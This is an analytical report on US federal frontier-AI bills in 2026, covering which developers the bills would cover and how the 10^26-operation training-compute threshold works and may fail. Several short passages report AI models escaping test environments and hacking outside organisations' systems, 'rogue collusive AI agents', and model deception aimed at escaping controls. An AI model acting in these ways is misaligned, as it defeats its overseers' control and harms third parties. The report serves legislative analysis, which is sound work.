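# Accountability for the most powerful AI systems in US federal bills: who would be covered and what they would owe

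## What the federal proposals are and how they came about

Frontier AI bills are proposed US laws that would place special duties on the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The first federal rule of this kind was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required companies to report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Members of Congress have tried to write such duties into statute since December 2024, with most of the attempts coming in the second half of 2026. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of them.

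The proposals differ on what a company would have to do, such as publish a safety plan or get the government's permission before releasing a model. They also differ on which companies would be covered. The question of coverage has to come first, because a company outside a bill's definitions has no duties under it.

### Models, developers and accountability

The federal proposals concern foundation models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed of the bills introduced this summer, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. To train a model, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into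 an output. Further training then turns this general-purpose model into a product. Running a finished model once costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, so these models have many users but very few developers.

The company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that puts it to use is a deployer. If a hospital builds an appointment assistant on a model rented from OpenAI, the hospital is a deployer and OpenAI is the developer. One company can be both. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines "deploy" more narrowly, as giving an outside party access to a frontier model so that it can use, change or copy the model or combine it with other software. Providing the model to an outside tester mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it.

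Bills on frontier AI mostly regulate developers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would also have imposed duties on auditors and on firms that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS.

In these bills, accountability means a duty, someone to answer to, and a consequence for failing. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a draft that six House members published in June 2026, includes all three. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could enforce the standards, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A voluntary scheme imposes no duty, so there is nothing to enforce or penalize. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026)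 and its allies made this complaint in a September letter to Senate leaders, writing that the AI companies' new promises of openness reach only as far as the companies allow.

### The proposals so far

A discussion draft is a text that members of Congress publish to collect comments. It has no bill number, and nobody has formally introduced it. An introduced bill has a number (H.R. in the House, S. in the Senate) and goes to one or more committees, where most bills stay. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical form and then either be signed by the president or, if vetoed, win a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors have to start again. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027 (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026), so the bills now in committee have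 about a month left.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Revoked by President Trump, January 2025 |
| December 2024 | S.5616, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Sens. Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I), Hassan (D) | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced, not enacted |
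| June 4, 2026 | GAAIA | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), Franklin (R), Houchin (R), Peters (D), Subramanyam (D) | Discussion draft, never introduced |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The same six | Introduced, not enacted |
| October 16, 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | None: a company's text, which Politico published | Not a bill in Congress |
| November 19, 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan (D) | Section-by-section summary released, with full text promised |
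| November 19 and December 2, 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline, then discussion draft |
| December 3, 2026 | MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Introduced |

Of the two oldest bills in the table, S.5616 would have set up a Commerce Department office to review the most advanced models before deployment, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would send them through an Energy Department testing program. GAAIA was less demanding and relied on published plans, audits and incident reports.

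The FRONTIER Act is an updated version of the parts of the GAAIA draft that concern the Commerce Department, which the sponsors reworked over seven weeks of comments, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), described duties that rise with the size of the developer. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. The bill tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) listed no further action as of September 9.

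Members of Congress announced the November and December proposals (Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI text and Schiff's bill) in news releases, which Targeted News Service reproduced. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, treat these three as the serious frontier bills now under consideration. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The blocking power is a return to something like S.5616.

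Plenty of other legislation surrounds these. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. A few touch the same ground:

- Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced a Secure AI Development Act in July, with mandatory testing in a secure environment before the most advanced models go into use.
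- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, according to Rep. George Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.
- A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level AI department, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
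- Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles for a governance framework and no bill text, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

### The state laws behind them

Congress had state legislation to draw on. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before GAAIA appeared. All three are now law, and the AEI report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Broadly, a developer must assess the severe harms its model could cause, take measures against them, publish its plan for doing so and report serious incidents to the state. New York allows 72 hours for an incident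 report, while California's deadline depends on the severity of the incident. Illinois requires an outside audit, whereas California and New York, as CSIS notes, only require a developer to disclose whether it used one. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the Illinois law on this point, as it would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

CSIS draws a political lesson from the states, where the most demanding proposals failed and those that passed resemble what the leading companies already did voluntarily. The main example of a failed proposal is SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The lesson fits the record up to June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends. The federal texts of November and December rest on the assumption that it no longer holds.

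The federal drafters followed the states closely, with small changes of wording. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) found that GAAIA departed from the California and New York laws in three places. It put a $50 million revenue floor into the basic definition of a frontier developer. It dropped the condition that a catastrophe's deaths or damage must come from a single incident. Its list of reportable incidents did not require actual harm, but omitted a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls. Seven weeks later, the July bill moved the revenue floor to its "large" tier, restored the single-incident condition and added deception to the list. It kept GAAIA's broader approach to harm, under which the theft of a model's weights, for instance, is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

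### What changed in 2026

At the start of 2026, federal policy was moving away from AI regulation. The Trump administration saw regulation mainly as a handicap in the race with China. In 2025 Congress had considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and that December the president ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would displace the state ones.

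Then in April Anthropic announced a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but its June executive order made the reviews voluntary. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the Mythos announcement, most visible among administration officials who had dismissed the security risks. GAAIA came out the same week as the executive order and soon after the Illinois vote. The privacy association IAPP, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, thought the timing was probably no coincidence.

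Few of the people who most wanted regulation were happy with GAAIA. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that passing it as written would be worse than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Brad Carson, who leads ARI, told Roll Call that this would be a "generational mistake."

Over the summer, several AI models got out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems, and members of Congress began to cite these break-outs when they argued for their bills. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, Rep. Erin Houchin pointed to a break-out that same week, but they had been revising the text since early June. The incidents better explain what came afterwards. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* of developers losing control of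 "rogue collusive AI agents" and praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies. Announcing the SAFE AI outline in November, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other firms (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of this produced a law before the elections. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as essentially gone. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,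 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, with control starting in January. Sanders said afterwards that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November analysis in the newsletter Transformer, there was little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though strong legislation had become much more likely.

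The new bills are stronger but have less Republican support. Three Republicans sponsored the July FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally signed on to Trahan's revision, although she says the two are still talking, and Hashim and colleagues count SAFE, which has one Republican backer, as the only bipartisan bill of the three. Any of them would need President Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority. His administration has also acted on its own, through a White House body called the SI Force, which has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would, in effect, put the administration's current practice into law. The newest legislation again comes from a state. California lawmakers opened their session in December with a batch of bills on frontier developers and self-improving AI, some of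 which could conflict with GAAIA if Congress ever took it up as written.

### Four ways to decide who is covered

Each proposal needs a rule for which models and companies it covers, and there are four options. A training compute test counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model and covers models above a set number. A capability test is based on what the model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. A release or use test depends on whether the developer sells access to the model, publishes its weights or only runs it inside the company. A company size test is based on revenue or spending on AI. Rep. Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for tying coverage to large research and development budgets, which leaves out start-ups.

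Bills can combine the tests. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses compute to define the model and money to sort developers into tiers. The choice of test matters most in awkward cases, such as a start-up that trains a small model cheaply, discovers that it is very good at breaking into corporate networks, and uses it only in-house. A capability test would cover that company at once, while a compute test or a size test would miss it and a release test would cover it only when the first customer used the model.

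## What counts as a frontier model: the training compute test

The federal bills most often define a frontier model by its training compute, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations.

### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act has a detailed version of the test, with three definitions that build on one another. In the House text, a foundation model is an AI model with certain general-purpose traits, a frontier model is a foundation model above the compute threshold, and a frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model. A model without the general-purpose traits is therefore not a frontier model, however much compute was used to train it.

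A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and adaptability, so a model trained only on protein sequences or weather records would probably not qualify, however much compute went into it. The model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce," which ties the bill to Congress's constitutional power over commerce. Because the wording includes "used," a model that a company runs only for its own staff can qualify.

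The definition requires training with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part, and an integer operation is the same for whole numbers. Developers often train with short, low-precision numbers because chips process them faster, but the definition counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

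A second sentence requires the developer to count the original run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data) and any reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. The total also includes any "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model." Without this sentence, a developer could stop the main run just below the threshold and call the rest of the training something else.

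The compute test misuses the term "substantial modification." The bill defines it as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But such a change may use no training compute. The definition also applies only to models that are already frontier models, so it cannot help determine whether a model has become one. The sponsors evidently meant further training. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill counts the original run "and any subsequent substantial modification," and does not mention fine-tuning or reinforcement learning separately. Because the bill itself names both, the error matters mainly in less common cases, such as a second round of general training on new data a year later. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment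 to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could resolve some of the ambiguity.

Last, a frontier developer is an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. A company that trained one such model and then left the business would still be a frontier developer, because it "has trained" one. The same clause refers to the compute figure in "subsection (l)," but the bill numbers its definitions and has no subsection (l). The reference is clearly to the twelfth definition, which covers frontier models.

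### Where 10^26 came from

The training compute threshold entered federal policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order defined "dual-use foundation model" in two complementary ways. The descriptive definition depended on whether a model could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security. Under the numerical definition, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

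The order did not explain how either number was derived. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 x 10^25 operations, so the general threshold was roughly five times higher. It would cover the next generation of models but not the existing one.

The order also covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The first Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have applied to data centers with that theoretical maximum capacity if their machines were in one place and had fast connections. At full theoretical speed, such a data center would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. At 40 percent of that speed, which is more typical of real training, it would need about a month.

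President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to define a frontier model, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The House drafters adopted the same formula in 2026. The FRONTIER Act omits the lower threshold for biological models, so a specialized biology model would need 10^26 operations to be covered, like any other model. It would probably fall outside the definition of a foundation model anyway.

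### The federal definitions side by side

| Proposal | What it covers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | "Advanced artificial intelligence system" | More than 10^26 operations to train, in Biometric Update's paraphrase |
| GAAIA (June 2026) | "Frontier model" | A foundation model above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations," counting later changes that "the developer of such model applies to such model" |
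| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | "Frontier model" | The same figure, counting later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier models | More than 10^25 operations, by David Sacks's account |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Frontier models | No statutory wording: Trahan released a summary and promised the full text |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | "Frontier models," in the sponsors' November announcement | Exact definition not obtained |
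| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced AI models, in Hashim and colleagues' description | Exact definition not obtained |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 10^26 threshold in the table's oldest bill as a high bar meant to leave out routine commercial AI.

The two House texts are almost identical, but their last few words could produce different results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 x 10^25 operations and sells it. A year later, it trains the same weights for another 4 x 10^25 operations and sells the result under a new name. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first model is "a preceding foundation model," so the total is 1.1 x 10^26, which is above the threshold. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), counts only the original run "of such model"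 and changes to "such model." The developer could argue that the second product is a new model whose count starts at zero. That argument is weak because the second product builds on weights that were already trained, but the FRONTIER Act's July wording leaves little room for it.

Anthropic's draft stands out for its lower threshold, 10^25. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, questioned whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley." The European Union also uses a 10^25 threshold. A bill that covers more models is not necessarily stricter, however. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER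 Act because of how it would treat the models it covered.

The gaps in the last rows matter because these are the proposals now under discussion. The November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office gives no compute figure for the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers what all three of the newest bills would require, but not how they define a covered model. The bills may keep 10^26, lower it or use another test.

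### How to estimate the count

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The standard estimate for a language model is

C = 6 x N x D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the model's weights. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter per token. The model first processes a token to make a prediction, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

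N counts only the parameters used for each token because many large models are "mixtures of experts," which send each token through a fraction of the network. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 400 billion for each token has an N of 400 billion.

Take that model, with N = 4 x 10^11, and train it on 40 trillion tokens, so that D = 4 x 10^13:

C = 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (4 x 10^13) = 9.6 x 10^25

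A model trained with 9.6 x 10^25 operations is 4 percent under the threshold of 10^26, so it is not a frontier model. If the developer then adds reinforcement learning that takes 10 percent as much compute as the original run, or 9.6 x 10^24 operations, the total rises to about 1.06 x 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer this close to the threshold therefore has to keep a running total of the compute used to train the model.

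The developer also has to choose how to count operations, because the FRONTIER Act does not prescribe a method. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them as needed. If the developer does this throughout the run, the chips repeat the whole first step, which adds about two operations per parameter per token. The factor becomes 8 instead of 6, and the original run alone comes to 1.28 x 10^26. The model is therefore under the threshold by the textbook formula but well over it if every operation the chips performed is counted. The words "trained using" fit the second count better, since the developer did use that computing power, but a company that wanted to avoid coverage could reasonably argue for the first.

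An outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, would together perform 8 x 10^18 useful operations per second if they achieved 40 percent of that rating. They would reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. This method requires the number of chips, the length of the run and the share of the rated speed achieved, and developers seldom publish all three.

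Compute is also counted separately for each model. A company that trains ten separate models at 9 x 10^25 each is not a frontier developer, even though it has used nine times the threshold amount in total. Small trial runs used to plan a larger one also seem to fall outside the count, because they produce other models.

### Models built from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with much less compute than the teacher needed. Suppose the teacher is the model from the worked example, and the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's output. Training the student takes 6 x (3 x 10^10) x 10^13, or 1.8 x 10^24 operations, which is less than 2 percent of the threshold.

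When a developer distills a model, the FRONTIER Act does not add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, because the developer has built a second model from the teacher's outputs rather than modified the teacher. So the student is not a frontier model, even if the teacher is. A company that distills its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but one that distills a rival's model through a paid service and trains nothing larger is not.

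It is less clear how to treat the compute spent running the teacher to produce the student's training data. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward step. For 10 trillion tokens, the teacher performs 8 x 10^24 operations, more than four times what the student's own training needs. The bill's list of what the total "includes" does not mention data generation, but "includes" does not make the list complete. In this example, the answer makes no difference under the FRONTIER Act, because even the combined total of 9.8 x 10^24 is below the Act's threshold. That total would also fall just short of a threshold of 10^25.

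A bill can explicitly cover distilled models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The July FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

Fine-tuning another developer's model is harder to classify because the new model keeps the original weights as its starting point. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it for legal work with another 10^22. The first company is clearly a frontier developer. The start-up's version is probably a frontier model too, since the definition adds the original training run to the later fine-tuning and does not require the same company to have done both.

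The text supports two readings of whether the start-up is a frontier developer. On the broad reading, it has trained a frontier model because its product took more than 10^26 operations in total. Every small firm or university lab that adapts a large open-weight model would then be a frontier developer, though the bill's heavier duties would still depend on revenue and spending. On the narrow reading, the start-up must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. The wording better supports this second reading. The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification. Those words, which GAAIA did not have, would be redundant if a developer could qualify by training a frontier model with any amount of computing power, however small.

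But under the narrow reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose the open-weight model was trained with 8 x 10^25 operations and a second company adds 3 x 10^25. The result, at 1.1 x 10^26, is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so nobody has any obligations for it. California's vetoed SB 1047 had an explicit rule for fine-tuning, under which adapting a covered model created a new one only if the work took at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A federal bill could adopt a similar rule and count the original developer's compute as well.

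### Abandoned runs and longer answers

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 x 10^26 operations but stops at 4 x 10^25 because the model is not improving. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so under a literal reading the company has not "initiated the training of" a frontier model. That reading would make "initiated" nearly redundant, so the sensible reading is that a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The bill does not specify what would prove that intention. A company could plan for 9.9 x 10^25 operations, see how the model turned out, and then decide to continue.

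Even on the sensible reading, the half-trained model is not a frontier model. The bill's incident-reporting rule concerns the weights of frontier models, so it would not apply if someone stole the half-trained model's weights.

If a developer abandons a training run after it passes the compute threshold, the resulting model may not count as a frontier model, because a model sitting unused on a disk is hard to describe as "made available or used" in commerce. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk suggests that it would be covered. That definition refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which makes sense only if a model can be a frontier model while it is in development or storage.

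The easiest case is the computing power a model uses to answer questions, which does not count because the definition covers only the computing power used to train it. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and they often do better on hard problems when they have more room to do so. A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. With the model from the worked example, an answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 8 x 10^16 operations, so it would take more than a billion such answers to match 10^26. Even then, a model trained with 9.6 x 10^25 operations would stay outside the bill, regardless of how much computing power it uses to answer.

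If the developer collects the model's answers and trains on them, that further training counts toward the compute threshold. If the training is reinforcement learning, the compute used to generate the answers very likely counts too. For a model already over the threshold, a new mode with much longer reasoning could be a "new feature", and so a substantial modification, if it made a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish an updated report on the model. The same upgrade to a model under the threshold would trigger no obligations, even if it improved the model's abilities just as much.

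## Whether training compute tracks danger

Congress wants to regulate models that could help cause a catastrophe, and a count of arithmetic operations is only a stand-in for that. The stand-in works if four things are true:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. More capable models have more potential for catastrophic harm.
3. A developer knows the compute total before training ends, and outsiders can check it.
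4. A high threshold spares small developers.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, wrote the standard defense of compute thresholds. They argued that developers were getting higher capabilities from ever larger training runs, and that many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. Developers also know a model's training compute early, and others can verify it. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and expected them to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed.

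Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued against thresholds the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Heim and Koessler also accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they and Hooker disagreed over whether it was good enough to write into law. Much of the evidence on how quickly a threshold goes out of date has appeared since then.

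### Compute and capability

Among models built at the same time with similar methods, one trained with ten times the compute is usually better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

For a statute, the relationship must also hold over time, because Congress would fix a number in one year and apply it to models that developers train several years later with different methods. The evidence on this point is much less favorable to the threshold, and the latest comes from Kaplan himself.

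In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to help set common limits on how fast they advance. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) assessed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. One problem he sees is that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

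That later stage can have a large effect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower, at 137 against 149. The index scores come from tests run under differing conditions, so a three-point gap may mean little, though a twelve-point gap is harder to dismiss.

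These comparisons are weaker evidence against the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, than against a threshold based on pretraining alone. If the extra stage had used a great deal of compute, the Act's total would have risen along with the score. But the total would not reflect the gain if a developer found a way to get more capability from each operation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its own capability index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. That was roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies began to focus more on reinforcement learning.

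### Anthropic's training totals

Kaplan also wrote in his post that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. "In many cases they used considerably less," he said, adding that public estimates had typically been too high.

The FRONTIER Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a figure for pretraining alone would not be enough to apply it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that Anthropic's totals include these later stages, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

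The two counts therefore nearly match, but they could differ for a model that starts from an older one's weights, since the House text adds the earlier training to the new. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably both continue pretraining existing models. If Anthropic restarted its count with each release, some Claude models could be below 10^26 by its method and above it by the Act's. Nesov also says Anthropic may have made one of its Opus models partly by distillation from the larger Mythos. In that case, the Act's count for that Opus model would leave out the compute used to train Mythos.

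If the counts agree, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under the July bill. Anthropic would not have to publish the bill's report on those models, and the rule on reporting stolen weights would not apply to them.

Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. Kaplan wrote "most," which leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. But a competitor that matched Anthropic's efficiency and never trained a model above 10^26 could sell models as good as some of those that advanced the frontier in 2026 and have no duties under the bill.

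David Sacks doubted that the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill still marked the frontier. The totals indicate that some frontier models were below 10^26 operations when he raised that doubt.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve fast enough for a developer to reach a given level of capability with about a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier.

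To measure this, they first needed a scale on which to compare old and new models. That is difficult because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within months or a few years, so a model from 2021 and one from 2025 have seldom taken the same useful tests. Ho and colleagues gave every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number, and assumed that

expected score = S(slope x (capability - difficulty))

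where S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about one half. The slope, which differs between benchmarks, determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores together. Two models can be compared without a single test in common, provided that other models took tests that overlap with both.

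The scale does not depend on any assumption about how capability grows with time or compute. The efficiency estimate compares how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same point on the scale. If the method had assumed a fixed link between compute and capability, that assumption would have determined the estimate in advance.

The table below applies the sixfold rate to the federal threshold. Because that rate is uncertain, the third column shows one half as fast. The costs assume that 10^26 operations take 20,000 H100-class chips about 145 days, as in the earlier example, and that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

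| Time since the first model | Compute for the same capability, at sixfold a year | At threefold a year | Rough cost at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| One year | 1.7 x 10^25 | 3.3 x 10^25 | $23 million |
| Two years | 2.8 x 10^24 | 1.1 x 10^25 | $4 million |

Suppose a model is trained with just enough compute for the bill to cover it. One year later, training an equally capable model would take a sixth of that compute, and after two years it would take less than 3 percent. Even at the slower rate, it would take only about a ninth of the bill's threshold after two years.

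There are two reasons to treat the second-year figure with some care. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a change in model design makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. An efficiency gain that a leading company finds at full scale may therefore shrink when a smaller developer tries the method on a smaller run. The smaller developer also has to know the method, and companies keep many of theirs secret.

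Kaplan's disclosure, by contrast, suggests that efficiency may have improved faster than calculated. The calculations rely on public figures for training compute, which he says were typically too high for recent Claude models. They understate the rate of improvement if the figures for older models were less inflated. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, guesses that it accounts for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress.

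Nesov applies similar arithmetic to one model. If training Fable 5.0 took 3 x 10^26 operations, and methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with 10^26. The Act covers only models above that number, so the new model would fall just outside it. Both the operation count and the efficiency gain are guesses, but neither is extreme.

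### Capability and harm

The inference from capability to harm is better supported, at least for general-purpose models. A model that gets better at writing and debugging software usually gets better at finding security holes too, even if no one intended it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, which much weaker models could not have done.

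But capability sets only an upper limit on what a model could do in the wrong hands, and the actual danger also depends on its safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, indicated that these models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.) A compute test would cover the better-protected models and leave out DeepSeek's.

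A developer could also add safety training to a model, or someone else could remove it from an open-weight one, with little change in total training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

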